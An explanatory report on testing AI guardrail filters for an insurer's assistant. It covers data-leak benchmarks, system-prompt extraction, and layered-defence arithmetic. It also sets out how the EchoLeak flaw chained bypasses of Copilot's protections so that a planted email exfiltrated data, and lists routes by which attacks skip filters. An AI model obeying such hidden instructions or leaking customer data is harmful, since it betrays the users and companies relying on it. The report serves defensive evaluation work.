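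A single exposed identifier doesn't always do harm. A first name left in a letter with no other identifiers reveals little, while a policy number could lead to the customer's file.

*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) scored whole pages instead of single identifiers. The test set was 500 pages of invoices, emails, letters and similar documents, labelled with an average of 24 identifiers each. About nine of these were critical, meaning names, contact details, or reference numbers that lead to a person. A page counted as leaking if the software missed even one critical identifier. Amazon Comprehend leaked on 96.8% of the pages that contained critical identifiers, and Google's service leaked on all of them.

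These results are far worse than the calculation would predict, mainly because of how the test worked. The software had to draw a box around each identifier on the image, and an identifier counted as protected only if its box had the right label and closely matched the one drawn by a person. For most of the systems that worked from extracted text, badly fitting boxes caused more failures than missed words. A chat filter removes characters instead of drawing boxes, so an insurer shouldn't expect 97% of its assistant's answers to leak.

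Another finding from the test does apply to chat. Neither Comprehend nor Google's service had a detector for any of the reference numbers, including policy numbers and customer numbers, so both would leave every policy number exposed. The insurer can fix this gap by writing a pattern for its own policy numbers, which products such as Bedrock Guardrails allow.

### Hidden instructions and planted secrets

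An assistant's hidden instructions can be confidential too. If the insurer's instructions let the assistant settle claims of up to €400 without evidence, anyone who reads them could make a false claim for €399.

The few scores for protecting such instructions come from vendors. In NeuralTrust's comparison, AWS's filter caught 98% of attempts to extract them. Kumar also tested a filter from the security company Pangea on 200 attacks, including 21 extraction attempts. The filter missed two attacks in total, so it caught at least 19 of the 21. But its precision of 75% implies it also flagged about 66 of the 200 harmless questions, many of which Kumar had deliberately written to resemble attacks.

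Both tests measure whether the filter recognises a request for the model's instructions, not whether the model reveals them. The model may also repeat part of its instructions in reply to an innocent question, which neither test would count. A test of leakage would have to compare the model's answers with its instructions and look for paraphrases as well as exact copies.

SecureIQLab's planned comparison would cover more of this ground. Eight of its 24 attack scenarios directly concern leaks:

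- Two test whether the product blocks personal data and payment card numbers that users type into prompts.
- Three test whether the assistant reveals confidential data. The tester asks for it directly, tries to obtain another user's data, or uses an injected instruction.
- Three concern the hidden instructions. The tester asks for them outright, tries to piece them together over many questions, and tries to use what they reveal to get round the restrictions.

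One false-alarm scenario uses a sixteen-digit number, and another uses order, ticket and invoice numbers that a filter might mistake for passwords or other credentials.

SecureIQLab plans to fill the test application with artificial personal data and "canary values", which are made-up secrets that appear nowhere else. If a canary turns up in an answer, it must have come from the protected data, so the tester doesn't need to judge whether the answer was confidential. Exact canaries are less useful for detecting paraphrased leaks, because a model that describes a secret plan in its own words may leave the canary out.

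A filter that examines one message at a time, as Google's Model Armor does, can't detect that someone is piecing the instructions together across twenty questions. It also can't identify data as another user's unless the application sends it the current user's identity.

The plan's use of default settings also matters more for leaks than for injections. SecureIQLab won't add custom rules, so a product gets no credit for letting the insurer specify what its policy numbers look like. One scenario combines injection with disclosure, but none of the eight mentions an agent sending data to an outside address, which is what happened in the best-known leak of this kind.

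### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a scholarly account of the case, based largely on Aim's report.

An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a single email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot drew on that email when the employee later asked it a question, the instructions could make it put confidential data into a web request that reached the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw potentially exposed any email or file that Copilot could read for that employee.

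Microsoft protected Copilot with a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, an output filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that allowed the page to load content only from approved sites. Aim's researchers bypassed each protection and combined the bypasses into one attack, using an email that read like normal business correspondence.

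A filter for personal data might not have helped either, because a confidential project plan may contain none of the names or numbers that the filter looks for. Copilot's visible answer could also seem harmless while a web address carried the data out.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun to fix it by April and finished in May, before the public disclosure. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

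EchoLeak shows that a determined researcher could defeat all of these protections together. Recall can't be calculated for any of them from this case, because nobody has published how many other attempts they stopped.

Customers also had little means of checking whether data had leaked. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so it might never have appeared in the customer's own monitoring. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims. An insurer that uses such an assistant would need the provider's logs of outgoing requests to find out whether any of its customers' data had leaked.

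## From a filter's score to the security of the application

A filter's recall doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, because the model may ignore an attack that gets through, and the application may not let the model act on it. Recall also doesn't account for attacks that take a route the filter doesn't cover.

### A miss rate of 15.7% and a success rate of 0.31%

Cisco's filter missed 15.7% of the attacks in Sendín's Dutch test. Suppose the insurer's filter does the same, the model obeys 20% of the attacks that reach it, and the application's permissions stop 90% of the resulting actions. The last two figures are invented. The share of attacks that succeed is:

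0.157 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.00314, or 0.31%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains the condition behind this kind of sum, which is that the layers must fail independently. In particular, the model must be as likely to obey the attacks that pass the filter as it is to obey attacks in general. If the attacks that pass are unusually persuasive and the model obeys 60% of them, three times as many succeed:

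0.157 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.00942, or 0.94%

The table shows both cases for 10,000 attacks. It assumes that, without a filter, the model would obey 20% of all attacks.

| | Attacks that reach the model | Attacks the model obeys | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Filter, model obeys 20% of what passes | 1,570 | 314 | 31 |
| Filter, model obeys 60% of what passes | 1,570 | 942 | 94 |

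The filter blocks 84.3% of attacks in both lower rows. In the last row, though, it stops only 53% of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, because many of the attacks it blocks would have failed anyway.

The attacks a filter misses may be the ones a model is more likely to obey. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a small open model obeyed 50% of planted instructions that claimed to be a requirement of the document's owner, but only 4% of those that posed as urgent notices and asked for secrecy. Each figure comes from 24 attempts, but the gap is too wide to be chance. A filter would probably also catch the urgent notices more easily, leaving the false owner requirements to reach the model.

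Layers that work in similar ways tend to miss the same attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found this for pairs of language models that judged agents' actions, and earlier research found it for a stack of seven jailbreak defences. Layers are even less likely to fail independently when an attacker deliberately targets them. In EchoLeak, researchers found a way past each of Copilot's protections and combined these bypasses in one attack.

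A second filter on the model's answers may therefore add less than its own score suggests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that its system detected 93.1% of jailbreak prompts to one model, and 93.9% once it also checked the answers. The second check caught about 12% of the jailbreaks the first had missed. Some of the missed jailbreaks may have produced harmless answers, leaving nothing for the second check to detect. For this reason, *GuardrailAgent* includes a separate test on jailbreaks that passed the first check and produced unsafe content.

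### Text that never reaches the filter

In most tests the filter checks every attack, but in a live application some attacks may bypass it. If a filter with 84.3% recall checks only 80% of the attacks on the insurer, its recall over all attacks is 67.4%, and the success rate in the first calculation rises from 0.31% to 0.65%. If attackers discover a route that bypasses the filter and all use it, the filter's recall over all attacks falls to zero.

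One such route is a direct call to the model. Companies often put the filter in a gateway, a service between their applications and the model. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that a background task may still have permission to call the model directly. At the insurer, this could be a nightly job that summarises incoming letters and was written before the company bought the gateway.

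Tool outputs are another route. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that a guardrail attached to a Converse call doesn't evaluate tool results, tool descriptions, or the details the model fills in when it requests a tool. If the assistant fetches the vet's invoice with a tool, the guardrail won't check the invoice, or the address if the model then asks to email the customer's bank details to a stranger. The developer has to add separate checks for both.

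Uploaded files can also go unscreened. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the built-in connection between Model Armor and Google's models doesn't support screening prompts that contain documents such as PDFs, so developers must send those to Model Armor themselves. Model Armor also skips any file or text larger than 4 MB.

The gateway's settings also determine which text the filter checks. According to agentgateway's *google model armor*, the gateway sends tool results to Model Armor by default, but a single setting can exclude them. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* says its gateway checks only the input unless the customer turns on output checks. A company could therefore buy a filter because it detects leaked data well, but leave the model's answers unchecked.

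Software faults can have the same effect. The December 2025 release notes in Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* record a fix for a fault that had stopped the gateway from detecting violations of the sensitive data filter. In August 2026, Kong fixed another fault that had kept its guardrail plug-ins from extracting the prompt's text from some requests. Model Armor itself could have been working correctly in both cases.

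### Filters that answer too late

A filter that runs as an online service will sometimes be slow or unavailable. The application can then "fail closed" by withholding the answer, or "fail open" by continuing without the check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes unfiltered. Google's platform also fails open if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error.

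Failing open keeps the service running, which is reasonable for an assistant that explains opening hours but a poor choice for one that can pay claims. When the filter hasn't run, Microsoft includes an error message in the response and advises developers to check for it. The insurer's developers could use that message to withhold the answer, but they have to write that step themselves.

Many assistants stream an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which can let a customer read text before the guardrail has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode in which the guardrail checks each piece before the customer receives it. Developers can instead choose a faster mode that sends the text immediately and checks it in the background. If the answer contains a stranger's diagnosis, the customer may have read it by the time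 the guardrail stops the rest. A test that recorded only whether the guardrail eventually flagged the answer would count this as a success. The faster mode also can't mask personal data.

### Miscounted blocks

A testing tool can record a filter's action incorrectly. Promptfoo, the tool that Wavestone used, can send attacks through Google's platform and count how many of them Model Armor flags. According to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, the tool recognises blocked prompts on this route but treats a blocked answer as a general error, so the block never reaches the part of the test that scores guardrails.

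Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks. Model Armor blocks 70 at the prompt and 20 at the answer, and 10 succeed, so the true block rate is 90%. The 20 blocked answers show up as errors. If the tester counts them as misses, the measured block rate is 70%. If the tester discards them, it is 87.5% (70 of 80). Promptfoo recommends calling Model Armor directly when testing answers, which avoids the problem.

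Mistakes can also make the filter look more effective than it is. A filter that flags a request may only log it, without blocking it. Google lets a company set a minimum level of protection for a whole project, and the standard command for connecting that minimum to its models starts it in "inspect only" mode. The insurer could test the filter, see that it flagged the attacks, and go live with a filter that blocks nothing. A developer can also attach different settings to a single request, and these override the project's minimum.

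Google's platform fails open, so a normal answer may mean that the check never ran rather than that the filter found the prompt harmless. Promptfoo advises testers to count skipped checks separately from clean results and to use Google's logs to tell them apart.

On AWS, a tester can confuse blocking with masking because the main status field has the same value whether the customer received no answer or a useful answer with one name removed. AWS's detailed trace shows the difference, but it also contains the unmasked values, so an insurer that copied the trace into its ordinary logs would be storing the data the filter was bought to protect.

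### Updates under the same version number

Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list more than a dozen changes to its filters since early 2025. Customers could not choose a filter version until May 2026. That September, Google automatically moved those who had chosen "Stable" to version 3 in most regions. It scheduled versions 1 and 2 for retirement in most regions on 17 December 2026.

Choosing a numbered version doesn't stop the filter from changing either. Google Cloud's *Filter version history* shows that Google released version 4 on 18 September 2026 and updated its injection and jailbreak filter on 12 November without changing the version number. Google says the update raised recall on indirect injections and tool calls, but it gives no figures. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) likewise lists a retrained injection detector in the notes for a release marked "stable".

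These updates probably help most customers, but they can change the false positive rate at a threshold the insurer chose with an older version. A test report should therefore give the test date as well as the version number.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Most of these faults would do little damage if the assistant had no power to do harm, which is the main argument for controlling its access to documents and tools from outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends deterministic controls, which apply regardless of what the model writes, wherever a company can express its security policy as fixed rules. Examples include read-only access, spending limits, lists of approved network addresses, and human approval for irreversible actions.

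At the insurer, the document search could take the customer's identity from her login and return only her own files. An attacker might persuade the model to request a stranger's file, but the search would reject the request because nothing in the conversation affects whose files it can return. Rewording the attack 200 times wouldn't help, whereas each new wording gives the attacker another chance to get past a filter.

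This kind of control needs its own test. SC Media, in an advisory on testing AI systems, warns that a model may decline a forbidden request that the system would have allowed. A tester who looked only at the model's answer would wrongly conclude that the control had worked. The insurer's testers should therefore bypass the model, call the search directly with one customer's login, and ask for another customer's file.

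For the same reason, *The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences with identical attack success rates can offer different guarantees. Before one of its tests, the paper predicted that a keyword filter would miss an attack whose key word wasn't on the list, while a sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the real system, would block every variant. Both could have an attack success rate of zero on a test that used only listed words.

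Limiting an assistant's permissions can't prevent every attack, because the assistant needs some power to be useful. If it can settle small claims, its permissions also let it follow a hidden instruction to approve a false one. Hand-written rules for recognising harmful actions can also be weak; in *Evaluate the Stack*, one set missed 52.9% of the harmful cases in an outside collection. Refusing every request for another customer's file is much easier than deciding whether a particular payment is fraudulent.

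### What a filter adds to those limits

Supporters of filters reply that filters reduce the number of attacks reaching the parts of the application that permissions can't fully protect. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a guard model combined with safety instructions in the prompt cut the success rate of 2,200 attacks on a research agent from 24.0% to 3.7%. The experiment was preliminary, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the guard model. The instructions may have contributed little. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a similar warning in the prompt made no measurable difference (20 of 144 attacks succeeded without it and 18 with it), but that test used a much smaller model.

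*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) used simulated robots to measure harm directly. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome. Every guardrail tested lowered that share substantially. With guardrails, the robots also completed fewer legitimate tasks, and the drop was roughly in line with each guardrail's false positive rate.

Results on office-style agents are less encouraging. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that adding a filter lowered attack success by only 15.3% on GPT-4o and raised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the filter interfered with the model's own refusals. An insurer can't assume that a filter with good recall will reduce harm in proportion to its recall, or at all.

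Filters also provide alerts. If the document search refuses a request for a stranger's file, the insurer knows that something went wrong, but not necessarily why. A filter on incoming documents can point to the invoice, and staff can then check other claims from the same sender. When attacks are rare, most alerts will be false, so staff could start with those followed by a refused tool call.

The survey recommends fixed controls to limit what the assistant can do and filters to reduce the remaining risk. That order seems right, because a filter bought first could give the false assurance that Mindgard warns about.

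### A test for the buyer's own application

A buyer needs to know how many successful attacks a filter would prevent in the buyer's own application, and how much trouble it would cause legitimate customers. No published score measures this, but a buyer could get a reasonable estimate in stages.

In the first stage, the insurer runs the candidate filters on live traffic in observe-only mode. It can count false alarms and also compare the number of calls to the model with the number of checks the filter completed. If the model handled 100,000 calls and the filter completed 97,500 checks, 2.5% of calls went unchecked, and the insurer needs to find out why.

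Next, the insurer should set each filter to flag the same share of legitimate requests, for example 1%. If one product's settings are too coarse to reach that share, the insurer can set the others to match that product's false positive rate.

The attacks should be new to the vendors and fit the insurer's documents and tools. Keeping some in reserve makes sense, because a vendor that learns from live traffic could train on the attacks already used.

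The insurer can then run every attack against a copy of the application, once with the filter and once without. An attack should count as successful only if it has a real effect, such as changing an account number or sending a planted secret out of the system. The testers also need to record which layer stopped each failed attack. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), an undefended system sometimes stayed safe because of the provider's filter with some models, because of the model itself with others, and sometimes just because the system behaved inconsistently. Such protection can disappear when the insurer changes models.

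This stage requires many attacks because few succeed. With the invented figures and permissions in place, 2% of attacks succeed without the filter and either 0.31% or 0.94% succeed with it. The table shows roughly how many attacks the insurer would need in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the testers count | If the model obeys 20% of what passes | If it obeys 60% of what passes |
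|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed despite permissions | 630 | 2,000 |
| Attacks that the model obeys | 55 | 175 |

Counting the attacks whose instructions the model follows takes far less work, and the insurer can test the permissions separately by calling the tools directly. The insurer should still run some attacks through the complete application, because the layers may not fail independently.

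Skilled testers should also run adaptive attacks on both versions of the application and record their attempts and hours. If they typically need 10 attempts without the filter and 200 with it, the filter makes the attack take about twenty times as much effort, and a buyer can weigh that effort against what a fraudster stands to gain.

AI in Testing Daily also suggests simulating an outage during a chat to check that the application stops safely. The test takes little time, and no detection score measures this behavior.

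Finally, the insurer has to repeat the tests. SC Media recommends new tests whenever the model, the document sources or the tools change, and the same applies when the filter is updated. Few companies can afford a full test each time. A cheaper routine would be to send the same small set of attacks and legitimate requests every night and investigate when the results change. A small firm could reasonably start with the log comparison, the outage test and the direct tests of permissions, none of which requires inventing a new attack.

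### Checking a filter without reading customers' messages

After launch, someone has to judge whether the filter's decisions were right, but privacy rules may prohibit staff from reading customers' messages. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose a way around this in *CorrectGuard*. All three work at Microsoft, which sells guardrails and faces the same restriction.

The method uses a second model, called a correctness model, which receives a message and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision was right. It learns from public prompts with known answers, so no person has to read a customer's message. Where the rules forbid even a model to read the text, the correctness model receives a fingerprint of the message instead. Software makes the fingerprint by removing personal data, converting the message into 3,072 ones and zeros that roughly represent its meaning, and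 adding random noise.

Faulkner and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets, using three freely available guardrails as stand-ins for commercial ones. They held out each dataset in turn, so they always tested the correctness model on one it hadn't been trained on.

| Guardrail | Decisions that were right | Best accuracy at judging those decisions | Accuracy with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
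| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The second column is the baseline, which is the accuracy of assuming that every decision was right. The best correctness models used GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples and beat the baseline by 11 to 26 percentage points. With fingerprints, the gain was at most three points, and the result for Qwen3Guard was slightly below the baseline.

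The correctness model's probabilities weren't reliable enough for the insurer to estimate a filter's overall accuracy by averaging them over a month of messages. Faulkner and colleagues grouped the predictions by their stated probability and compared each group's average with the share of decisions that were actually right. Even for the best correctness model, the average gap was 20.6 percentage points. An insurer with an estimate of 90% therefore couldn't rule out a true accuracy of 70%. This check doesn't cover the GPT-5.4 versions, which gave verdicts without probabilities.

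Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is better for ranking decisions than for estimating accuracy. The best rankings picked out 24% to 36% of decisions, depending on the guardrail, with an error rate of at most 10%. A company could accept those decisions and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive filter. With fingerprints, the equivalent share was below 2% for two of the three guardrails.

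The insurer could get a better estimate of overall accuracy more simply, by asking a random selection of customers for permission to read their messages. With 400 messages and a true accuracy near 90%, the estimate would usually be within three percentage points, provided the customers who agreed were typical. But if 1% of messages were attacks, the sample would contain only about four attacks, far too few to estimate recall.
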